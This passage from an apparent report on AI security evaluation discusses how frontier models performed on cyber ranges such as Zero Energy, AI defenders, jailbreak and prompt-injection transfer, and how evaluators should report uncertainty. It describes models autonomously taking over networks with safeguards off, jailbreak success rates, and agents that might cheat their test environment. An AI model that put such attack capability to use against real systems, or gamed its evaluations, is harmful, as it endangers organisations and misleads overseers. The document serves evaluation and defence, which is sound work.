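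*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on several kinds of network. The model had scored 93% on Cybench. It captured 14 of 27 flags (52%) on a commercial practice network of 15 machines, and 67 of 164 (41%) on eight simulated networks from an open-source platform. On two professional ranges, built for companies and armed forces, it eventually took over the whole network.

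So success did not fall steadily as the networks became more realistic. Time limits probably explain much of this pattern. The model had one hour on each open-source network and about eight hours on the practice network, but the professional ranges had no time limit, and one of them took about 48 hours over five sessions. An evaluator would have been badly wrong to predict the result on the professional ranges from the 41%, or the result on the open-source networks from the 93%.

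All of these networks were undefended. AISI notes that its ranges at the time had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. In April, it therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

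### Zero Energy, a hardened network

In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a much harder target that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately built way through them. A model receives only the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network.

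AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The "five hours" in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) refers to the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long.

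Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that AISI attached to the result. Some made the test easier than an attack on a real company would be, and others made it harder:

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | Easier than with the public version of the model |
| Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to alerts | Easier than on a network with a security team |
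| A router error let the models reach protected internal systems directly | Easier than AISI intended |
| Some Windows protections were off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier than on a fully protected, up-to-date network |
| The network was small and tidy, with no real users and no neglected old systems | Harder than on many real networks |
| No human guided the model | Harder than for an attacker who can step in |

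The 100% success rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what these models could do to real companies. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use, and nobody can tell from this test whether those would be easier or harder for the models to attack.

The router error is the most important caveat to this result because it let the models skip the first stage AISI had intended, breaking into the network's outward-facing computers. The test is therefore strong evidence that they can take over a hardened network from a favourable position, but weaker evidence that they can reach that position. The rest of the attack was still not easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time.

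Twelve successes in 12 runs are also stronger evidence about this network than about others. If the runs are independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably at least 74%. But all 12 runs had the same target, so AISI has a sample of one for estimating the share of similar networks that the model could take over. A single success is statistically compatible with any share from about 3% to 100%.

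This result is hard to compare with April's because both the model and the network changed. Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, the easier range, in 30% of its attempts, while the Astra models completed Zero Energy, the harder one, every time. Unless the router error made Zero Energy easier than The Last Ones, the best models improved a great deal in about seven months. The comparison can't show how much of that improvement was specific to networks of this type.

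Scores on short exercises gave almost no indication of how differently GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would perform on Zero Energy. In tests by Irregular, the two models averaged 94% and 100% on short network-attack exercises. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. The formula for The Last Ones suggests a reason, since a model that completes 94% of its steps would finish a 32-step attack only 14% of the time. Irregular's longer scenarios, on which the models averaged 27% and 59%, predicted the difference better. When models solve nearly all the short exercises, an evaluator can learn more from a few long tests than from many short ones.

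The Zero Energy result also helps in judging whether the models have reached what OpenAI calls the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached this level. Zero Energy is direct evidence for the second criterion, because the models had only a goal and developed new techniques to reach it. A test on one simulated network can't show whether a model meets the first criterion, which is about many real systems.

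Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict AISI's finding, but the two organisations used "hardened" for different kinds of target. Irregular tested the model on a range of current products, while AISI tested it on one company network. A claim that a model can or can't defeat hardened systems should list the defences that were in place.

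NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This is a reasonable warning, but as a forecast it goes well beyond the evidence from one simulated network. Organisations with weak security had cause for concern in April, when Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, and Zero Energy gives better-protected ones a reason to reconsider too.

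### What happens when somebody fights back

A model could set off any number of alerts on Zero Energy without consequence, but on a monitored network it would have to avoid detection or act faster than the defenders. GPT-6 Astra did barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's exercises in evasion (avoiding detection), at 52% compared with 51%. The improvement on Zero Energy may therefore not carry over fully to monitored networks.

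Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested this kind of change directly, though with an older model. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker on four networks without a defender, then put AI defenders on the same networks and ran the attacker again. The defenders could change passwords, block connections and isolate computers during the attack. They also had administrative access and full documentation of the network. On the two professional ranges, they started 30 minutes before the attacker.

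The security company Alias Robotics led the study. Its partner CYBER RANGES, which sells cyber exercises, supplied the two professional ranges. The defenders were Opus 4.6 and Alias Robotics' own smaller model, alias2-mini.

The paper's headline result is that defenders cut the attacker's success from 100% to between 0% and 55%. The full results are more mixed:

| Network | No defender | Most effective defence | Least effective defence |
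|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | 6 of 6 flags | 0 flags | 4 flags |
| 30 computers | 20 of 30 flags | 0 flags | 21 flags |
| Professional range A, a company | 11 of 13 computers | 6 computers | 11 computers |
| Professional range B, two organisations | 16 computers | 0 computers | 0 computers |

The 55% is the defended result divided by the undefended one on range A, where the attacker took control of six computers instead of 11. By the same calculation, the least effective defences left the attacker with 67% of its success on the six-computer network, 105% on the 30-computer network and 100% on range A. Across all the defences tested, the figure ranged from 0% to 105%. On the six- and 30-computer networks, the least effective defence was a single defender placed on one computer, which the attacker could usually work around.

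The "100%" also needs correcting, because the attacker captured only two-thirds of the flags on the 30-computer network even with no defender. This shortfall also distorts the paper's measure of defensive success, the share of flags the attacker did not capture. One defender received a 33% success rate when the attacker captured 20 of the 30 flags, the same number it captured with no defender.

Two of the zeros came from the 30-computer network, where the successful defenders blocked incoming connections on every machine and made all the servers unreachable. This stops an attacker, but it would also stop a company's staff and customers from using the servers. The researchers scored these tests by flags, so a defender lost no points for shutting the network down. A real security team usually has to keep services running, so its results would probably be worse.

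On range B, the attacker also had much more time in the undefended runs than in the defended ones. Without defenses, it took control of 16 computers in about 48 hours over five sessions. The defended runs lasted 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes, until the researchers stopped them because the attacker was making no significant progress. It is fairer to compare the defended runs with the first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes. The attacker reached only three computers in that session and none in the defended runs.

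In the shorter of these runs, the defender may not have caused the attacker's failure. The defender, Alias2-mini, put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, and it monitored the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to security measures that were already in place.

Range A shows how much the outcome can vary by chance. In the first of two undefended sessions, the attacker took control of six computers, partly because some workstations crashed. In the second it took 11, and the researchers used this higher count for comparison. The attacker also took six in the run against the Opus 4.6 defender, so the number of computers alone does not show that the defender helped. The attack time is better evidence that it did, because the attack took 12 hours 9 minutes, compared with 4 hours 11 minutes in the second undefended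 session. Even so, the attacker took control of the company's central account system, so a score of 55% (six computers out of 11) understates the attack's success.

Adding a defender changes the target, so the loss of success is a raw drop in the sense used for password guessers and jailbreaks. The study did not compare it with a reference attack, such as one by an equally capable agent developed on defended networks. Part of the drop may therefore reflect Opus 4.6's inexperience with defenders, which a determined attacker could overcome with practice.

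Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain useful tests as models improve, because attackers and defenders will improve together. They may be right, but they used only one attacking model in the defended tests, so they have no evidence about how the balance changes between model generations. In their data, skill at attack did not match skill at defence. Alias2-mini captured none of the 164 flags on the open-source platform as an attacker, but as a defender there it prevented almost exactly as many captures as Opus 4.6.

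### Agents on networks that are in use

Simulated networks contain only what their builders put there. In December 2025, researchers from Stanford University and Gray Swan published a comparison of AI agents and ten security professionals, all looking for flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The main result, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite, is that an agent system called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten people. ARTEMIS found nine genuine flaws, and 82% of the flaws it reported were valid.

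Comparing ARTEMIS with professionals on the same network gives a measure of how hard the target was, which most tests of AI hacking lack. If ARTEMIS had found nine flaws and nobody else had tried, readers would not know whether this was impressive. Its rank of second among eleven competitors shows that its skill was useful outside exercises.

The ranking does not show what share of the university's flaws ARTEMIS found, because nobody knows how many there were. It also covers only one university and ten people, and a bank's network might have favoured the professionals. The university had agreed to the test, so its staff may have reacted to alerts differently than they would to a real intruder. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can find flaws on a live network than that they could attack one without being stopped.

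Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security evaluations. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed passwords.

These cases show that the models' hacking skills also work on systems that weren't built for tests. We can't calculate a success rate from them because nobody has published how many real systems the models tried and failed to enter. The cases also suggest that the hardest benchmarks may be a poor guide to the most common danger, because a model that can't defeat a hardened product can still get into an organisation that leaves its passwords where others can find them.

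### What reports of real attacks can show

Incident reports are the most realistic evidence, because the attackers, victims and defences are all real, but they are also the hardest to turn into a rate. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks affected organisations in several sectors. The attackers used software designed for authorised security tests, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

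The number of incidents that an agency hears about depends on three things:

reported incidents = attempts × success rate × share that victims detect and link to AI

A threefold rise could mean that attackers tried three times as often with the same success rate, that their success rate tripled, or that investigators became better at recognising the involvement of AI. An evaluator who wants to know whether high scores on ranges carry over to real networks needs the success rate, which can't be worked out from the total. The NCSC's emphasis on speed, scale and lower costs suggests that the number of attempts has grown, but the NCSC has not published a breakdown.

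The absence of incidents is just as hard to interpret. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. This report and the later statement could both be true, because AI can assist a growing share of attacks while the number of flaws that attackers exploit stays about the same. A quiet period also does not show that the models would fail against real networks, since attackers may not yet have had access to the best models, or their victims may not have noticed them.

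AI developers are sometimes better placed to count failures, because they can see how people use their models. In November 2025, Anthropic described a campaign that it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. These figures are closer to a success rate than anything a victim could report, since a victim knows only about the attack on itself. But they cover a single group, which chose its own targets and which Anthropic caught. Developers have no such record of attackers who run open models on their own computers.

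## How evaluators should report what a result says about untested targets

Most failed attacks go unrecorded, so forecasts about new targets have to come from tests. Readers can judge such a forecast only if evaluators publish enough about the test, and there is still little official guidance on what to publish about transfer.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, CAISI released a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models on benchmarks. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's proposals that evaluators publish results for individual test items as well as averages, and that they qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers also want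 evaluators to repeat every test. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times and found that models had become steadily more accurate since early 2024 but only marginally more reliable.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February, distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the test contains only a sample of that population, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for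 its accuracy on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%.

Both intervals cover only new questions put to the same model. To support a claim about transfer, an interval would have to cover a different model, website or network.

The widest international guidance has the same gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) in July. The guidance advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, use varied test items and match real conditions of use as far as is practical. But it excludes red-team tests, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, and a claim about an attack on an untested target usually involves all three. The Network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers'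 evaluations to have external validity, meaning that test results also hold in the real world. CAISI describes understanding how attacks do and don't transfer between models as one of the field's hard problems.

### What evaluators published with three results

Three results from 2026 show how much practice varies:

| | AISI on Zero Energy | OpenAI on jailbreaks | The prompt-injection competition's replay |
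|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The models' training, which outsiders can't inspect | Not given with the figures | The model each attack had beaten |
| Targets | One simulated network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 named models |
| Tries | 11 and 12 completed runs by the two successful models | Not given with the figures | One per attack on each model |
| Safeguards and defenders | Models' safeguards off, nobody responding to alerts | Not given with the figures | Companies' filters off |
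| Comparison | An older model on the same network | An older model | Each attack rerun on the model it had beaten |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is careful to state its test conditions. In the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on, as in public use. Such warnings can also reach a wider audience through the news. Thesis9's article *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the lack of safeguards, the lack of a security team and the setup error in its first paragraph. But AISI tested only one network, so its results can't be used to calculate how much success varies between networks.

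OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are harder to interpret because the comparison depends on where the jailbreaks came from. If testers had collected them by attacking Sol and keeping whatever worked, Sol would look weaker than Astra even if the two models were equally resistant to new jailbreaks. Collecting them on Astra in the same way would bias the comparison in Sol's favour.

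The average could also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the set contains ten kinds of jailbreak with equal numbers of requests. Astra might fail to refuse 8.5% of the requests of each kind, or it might refuse every request of nine kinds and fail to refuse 85% of the tenth. An attacker would much prefer the second case, because they could use only the tenth kind.

OpenAI also tests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. This is a transfer test, because the jailbreaks were found on an earlier model or version (the source) and are tried on the new one (the target). It shows whether old weaknesses have returned, but it is weak evidence about how well Astra resists new jailbreaks.

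The competition's organisers published the most useful data of the three, including the full transfer matrix and the rerun rates. The main thing they left out is each attack's history, including the model on which a participant first developed it.

### Why millions of guesses can amount to four observations

Even with the full results, evaluators can easily overstate how much they know about other targets. In the MAYA tests, the password guesser FLA, trained on RockYou, guessed 31.53% of LinkedIn's passwords, 17.31% of 000webhost's, 30.10% of Mail.ru's and 18.71% of Taobao's. Giving the average, 24.4%, as the expected rate at a fifth site would overstate what the tests show, because all four results were more than five percentage points away from it.

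Pooling the passwords from all four sites makes the estimate for an untested site look too precise. If each test set had 100,000 passwords, the evaluator would have 400,000 results, and the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 24.3% to 24.5%. None of the four sites has a result close to that range. The interval is so narrow because the calculation treats every password as an independent draw from one big population, although passwords from the same site have much in common.

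For a forecast about a new site, each site counts as one observation. The appropriate range is a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the next observation rather than the average:

prediction interval = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of sites and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the sites differ. The 1 under the square root represents the new site's own difference from the average, and the 1/n represents the uncertainty in that average. The multiplier t allows for having estimated s from only a few sites. For 95% coverage with four sites, it is 3.18, so

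24.4 ± 3.18 × 7.44 × 1.118 = 24.4 ± 26.5

The interval runs from zero (raised from a slightly negative value, which is impossible) to about 51%, so FLA might guess anywhere from almost none to about half of the fifth site's passwords. Testing more passwords or allowing more guesses would not solve this problem, because there would still be only four sites.

More sites would help, up to a point. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the intervals would be:

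| Sites tested | 95% prediction interval for the next site |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0% to 51% |
| 6 | 4% to 45% |
| 10 | 7% to 42% |
| 20 | 8% to 40% |
| Very many | 10% to 39% |

The last row still has a wide range because sites really differ. To narrow the range further, an evaluator would have to find out why they differ and make separate forecasts for different kinds of site.

The formula depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that success rates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. These four rates don't look normally distributed, since two are near 31% and two near 18%, but four observations are too few to tell. A normal distribution also allows success rates below zero, which are impossible. An evaluator can avoid these by doing the same calculation on the logarithm of the odds of success and converting the answer back. The interval then runs from 7% to 57%, so its limits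 depend noticeably on the assumed distribution, but it is still very wide.

The other assumption is that the sites are a random sample of those the forecast is about. Corrias and colleagues chose their sites partly to compare languages and cultures, and could choose only from sites whose passwords had leaked. Sites with good security are less likely to be among them. No formula corrects for this, so the true uncertainty about a bank in 2026, for example, is larger than the interval indicates.

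A simpler calculation doesn't assume a bell curve. If the four tested sites and the untested fifth are random draws from the same population, each is equally likely to have the highest success rate, or the lowest. The fifth therefore has a 20% chance of a higher rate than any tested site, a 20% chance of a lower rate than all of them, and a 60% chance of a rate between 17.31% and 31.53%. An evaluator would need to test 39 sites for their range to have a 95% chance of containing the next site's rate.

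Retention is no easier to forecast. FLA's retention from RockYou was 87% on LinkedIn, 54% on 000webhost, 55% on Mail.ru and 41% on Taobao, an average of 59%. The same formula gives an interval from zero to 128%.

AI evaluators face the same problem when they count attempts. Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82% of attempts on agents that use software tools succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. Calculating an interval that narrow requires treating about 90,000 attempts as independent. But the attempts came from 18 scenarios and 13 models, and success rates varied widely between models. The interval reasonably describes chance variation within this competition, but a company with a new model or kind of agent should expect a much wider range.

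### Identifying the source and the targets

An evaluator should first state what the attack was developed on and what it was used against. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the conditions of an attack before measuring its success, including whether the attacker developed it on the target or on another model. A success rate that combines both kinds of attack is hard to apply to other systems.

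A model's name is often not enough to identify a target. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so a jailbreak could work from one account and fail from another. Reports should give the version, date, settings and type of account. For hacking tests, they should also describe the network and the software versions on it.

The evaluator should explain how they chose the targets. The best way to forecast results on untested systems is to list all the systems of interest, such as every AI assistant with more than a million users, and test a random sample. Few evaluators can do that, because they need permission or access. They can still publish their starting list and say which systems they left out and why. If they chose targets for being difficult, as AISI did with Zero Energy, they should tell readers not to treat the result as typical.

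Readers should also know who helped to design the evaluation. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developers of the systems they test. The competition paper does this well, disclosing that Anthropic proposed the competition and gave suggestions on its design. Anthropic's models had the lowest attack success rates, and the disclosure lets readers weigh that connection. The organisers also hid the models' names from participants, which makes favouritism less likely.

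The requests in a jailbreak test need the same explanation, since a success means little if the request was harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a well-known study and judged that only one was a request that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A high success rate on the other nine might show that the model was being helpful.

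### The whole matrix, with something to compare it to

Readers need every cell of the transfer matrix and the number of attempts behind each one. In the password example, the average of 24.4% is more than five percentage points away from every site's result. The full matrix, unlike the average alone, lets a company look at the targets most like its own systems and lets a researcher calculate intervals or give the targets different weights.

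Publishing results for individual attacks is better still. In a NIST example from ordinary benchmarks, models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks. On one task they answered individual questions fairly consistently, while on the other they more often got the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. An average over a set of attacks can likewise hide how consistently each attack works.

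Each target also needs a reference attack, because without one nobody can tell poor transfer from a hard target. It should get the same time, money and number of tries as the transferred attack. If the evaluator can't run one on every target, running one on a few is better than on none, provided the report lists which targets have it.

The rerun rate takes much less work to measure, since the evaluator already has the attacks and the source. It matters most when the evaluator kept only attacks that had succeeded, because some of those succeeded by chance.

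### Tries, spending and safeguards

Evaluators should report a success rate with the number of tries, the time limit and the spending limit. Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the number of tries matters. They sent 160 requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and counted a request as a success if any answer complied. The success rate was 83%. Other researchers had reported 88% on that model for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

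The most informative format is a short series, such as the attack's success rate after one, ten and 100 tries, so that readers can pick the figure that fits their situation. A service that locks an account after three failures should use the one-try figure, and the developer of an open model, which attackers can run on their own computers, should use the 100-try figure.

Evaluators should also say whether performance was still improving when the test ended. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt on its ranges. Its performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. The score is therefore a low estimate of what an attacker who used more tokens could achieve with the same model.

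A hacking test may switch off the model's refusals, as AISI did, to measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. It may also leave out the target's defenders. A report should list both omissions because the two safeguards protect against different attackers. Someone running an open model can remove its refusals but still has to deal with the target's security team.

### Fresh tests and old attacks

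OpenAI provided an example of why tests need fresh material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, and the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. An evaluator could separate these explanations by testing a model that finished training before either set of flaws became public. If that model also did much worse on the newer flaws, they are probably harder.

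NIST has begun a programme to test models on data they can't have seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that process images as well as text. ISED recommends that evaluators keep a large share of their test material private. Evaluators can then check the scores on the private and public parts against each other.

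A hacking agent can also find the answers during the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest giving another agent a fixed budget and asking it to cheat. If that agent can't break into the test environment after spending $10,000, for example, and the real tasks cost less than that, cheating is less likely to explain the scores. They accept that this is no guarantee.

For jailbreaks and prompt injections, contamination usually lowers the success rate, because the developer may have trained its model to resist the attacks in the test. Evaluators should therefore report when the attacks were written, whether they were public, and whether the target's developer had received them.

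### Stating the claim

Evaluators should use all of this information to make a claim that readers can check against the evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between using red teaming to find failures and using it to measure how often they happen. One confirmed success shows that an attack can work on a target. Estimating how often it works on that target takes many attempts, and evaluators need to test many targets to estimate how often it works on others.

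Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but adds that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. This form of claim is useful because it includes both a finding and a limit, but it should also list the defences that count as "fully hardened".

### Does only the best attack matter?

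A security team might reasonably object that averages are irrelevant, because an attacker will use whatever works best. According to the Princeton comment, CAISI's draft recognises that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior." Abdelnabi and colleagues want evaluators to report worst-case performance and the frequency of critical failures alongside the average. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants still succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

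In the password matrix, FLA guessed an average of 30.6% of RockYou's passwords when trained separately on four other sites, but 45.1% when trained on one of them, LinkedIn. An attacker who had all four files and could complete four full runs would guess at least 45.1%, so RockYou's security team should plan for that figure rather than the average.

An attacker could do better than the best result in a test. That result tends to rise with the number of attacks the evaluator tries, so a "worst case" from ten attacks is not comparable with one from a thousand. It may also understate the risk to an untested target. If five targets are drawn at random and only four are tested, there is a one-in-five chance that the fifth is the worst hit. Reports should therefore give the best attack's success on each target, the number of attacks tried and the full matrix of results, from which readers can work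 out the average.

### The cost of more targets

Testing more targets costs money, which is a strong objection for some tests. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in total, but the network took five months to build, and most evaluators could not build ten like it.

Replaying texts is far cheaper. Adding one more model to the competition's replay would have taken at most 2,679 further runs, and an evaluator can often afford more targets by making fewer attempts on each. If b is the standard deviation between targets and w is the standard deviation between attempts on the same target, then

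variance of the average = b²/n + w²/(n × m)

where n is the number of targets and m is the number of attempts on each. Suppose the average success rate is 24.4%, b is 7.4 points as in the password example, and w is 43 points, roughly what a rate of 24.4% implies when each attempt either succeeds or fails. With 1,200 attempts in total, 300 on each of four targets give a standard error of 3.9 points, and 100 on each of 12 targets give 2.5 points. The second design is more precise for the same number of attempts, and it gives a much better idea of how targets differ.

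An evaluator who can test only one target can still publish a useful result by limiting the claim to that kind of target, as AISI did for Mythos Preview in April.

### What to publish and what to hold back

A published matrix could also help attackers, since it shows which models were the source of the most widely effective attacks. But the text of an attack would help them far more, and evaluators can publish the percentages without it. ISED recommends three levels of disclosure. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more sensitive material, and developers get the details they need to fix their systems.

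Dziemian and colleagues followed a similar plan:

| Who received it | What the organisers shared |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The transfer matrix, the test environment without its attack texts, and 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL but no closed model |
| Developers that took part | Attacks on their own models and on open models |
| The UK's AISI and CAISI | The full dataset |

The organisers also offer to test other models on the full set of attacks, so a developer can get a score without seeing the texts. They were less strict in the paper, which ranks 27 attack strategies by success rate and prints a few examples. The ranking and examples are probably more useful to an attacker than the matrix.

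Holding back the attack texts makes transfer harder to study. The 95 public attacks are about a third of those from Qwen3 VL in the replay, and the organisers chose them because they did not transfer to closed models. Anyone who studies transfer using only these texts will underestimate it. Outsiders also can't check the matrix, but one of the two government institutes could rerun a random sample of its cells and publish how closely the results agree, without releasing any attacks.

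If even the percentages seem too sensitive, evaluators can replace the models' names with letters in the public version and give the names to the developers and institutes. Readers could still see how much success varies between targets and calculate a prediction interval. They could not look up a particular product, so withholding names makes sense only when the danger is specific and the developer needs time to fix it.

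### A model statement

Suppose a team has tested whether prompt injections developed on one AI assistant, A, also work on five others. The results are invented:

| Assistant | Success of injections developed on A | Success of injections developed on the assistant itself | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| C | 31% | 40% | 78% |
| D | 22% | 44% | 50% |
| E | 8% | 32% | 25% |
| F | 27% | 36% | 75% |

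The team could publish this statement with the table:

> The team wrote 200 prompt injections while working on Assistant A and tested them, unchanged, on five other assistants. Success rates on the five ranged from 8% to 31%, compared with 45% in a fresh run on A, and three injections worked on all five. This shows that injections developed on A can work unchanged on other widely used assistants. The five are the most widely used assistants that allowed testing, not a random sample. For a sixth assistant, the 95% prediction interval is 0% to 50%, assuming that it resembles a random draw from the same population and that success rates roughly follow a bell curve. The test does not support an estimate for later versions, or for attackers who rewrite an injection after it fails. Each injection had one try; with ten tries, average success rose from 20% to 34%. The assistants' normal filters were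 on, but nobody was monitoring for attacks. The team wrote the injections in the month before the test and had not shared them with any developer. It has since given them to the developers and a government institute, but has not published them. For comparison, the team spent the same time writing 200 injections on each of the other assistants. The annex gives the results for all 36 combinations of source and target, with exact versions and dates. It also gives the automated judge's error rates on each assistant, based on a sample of decisions checked by people.
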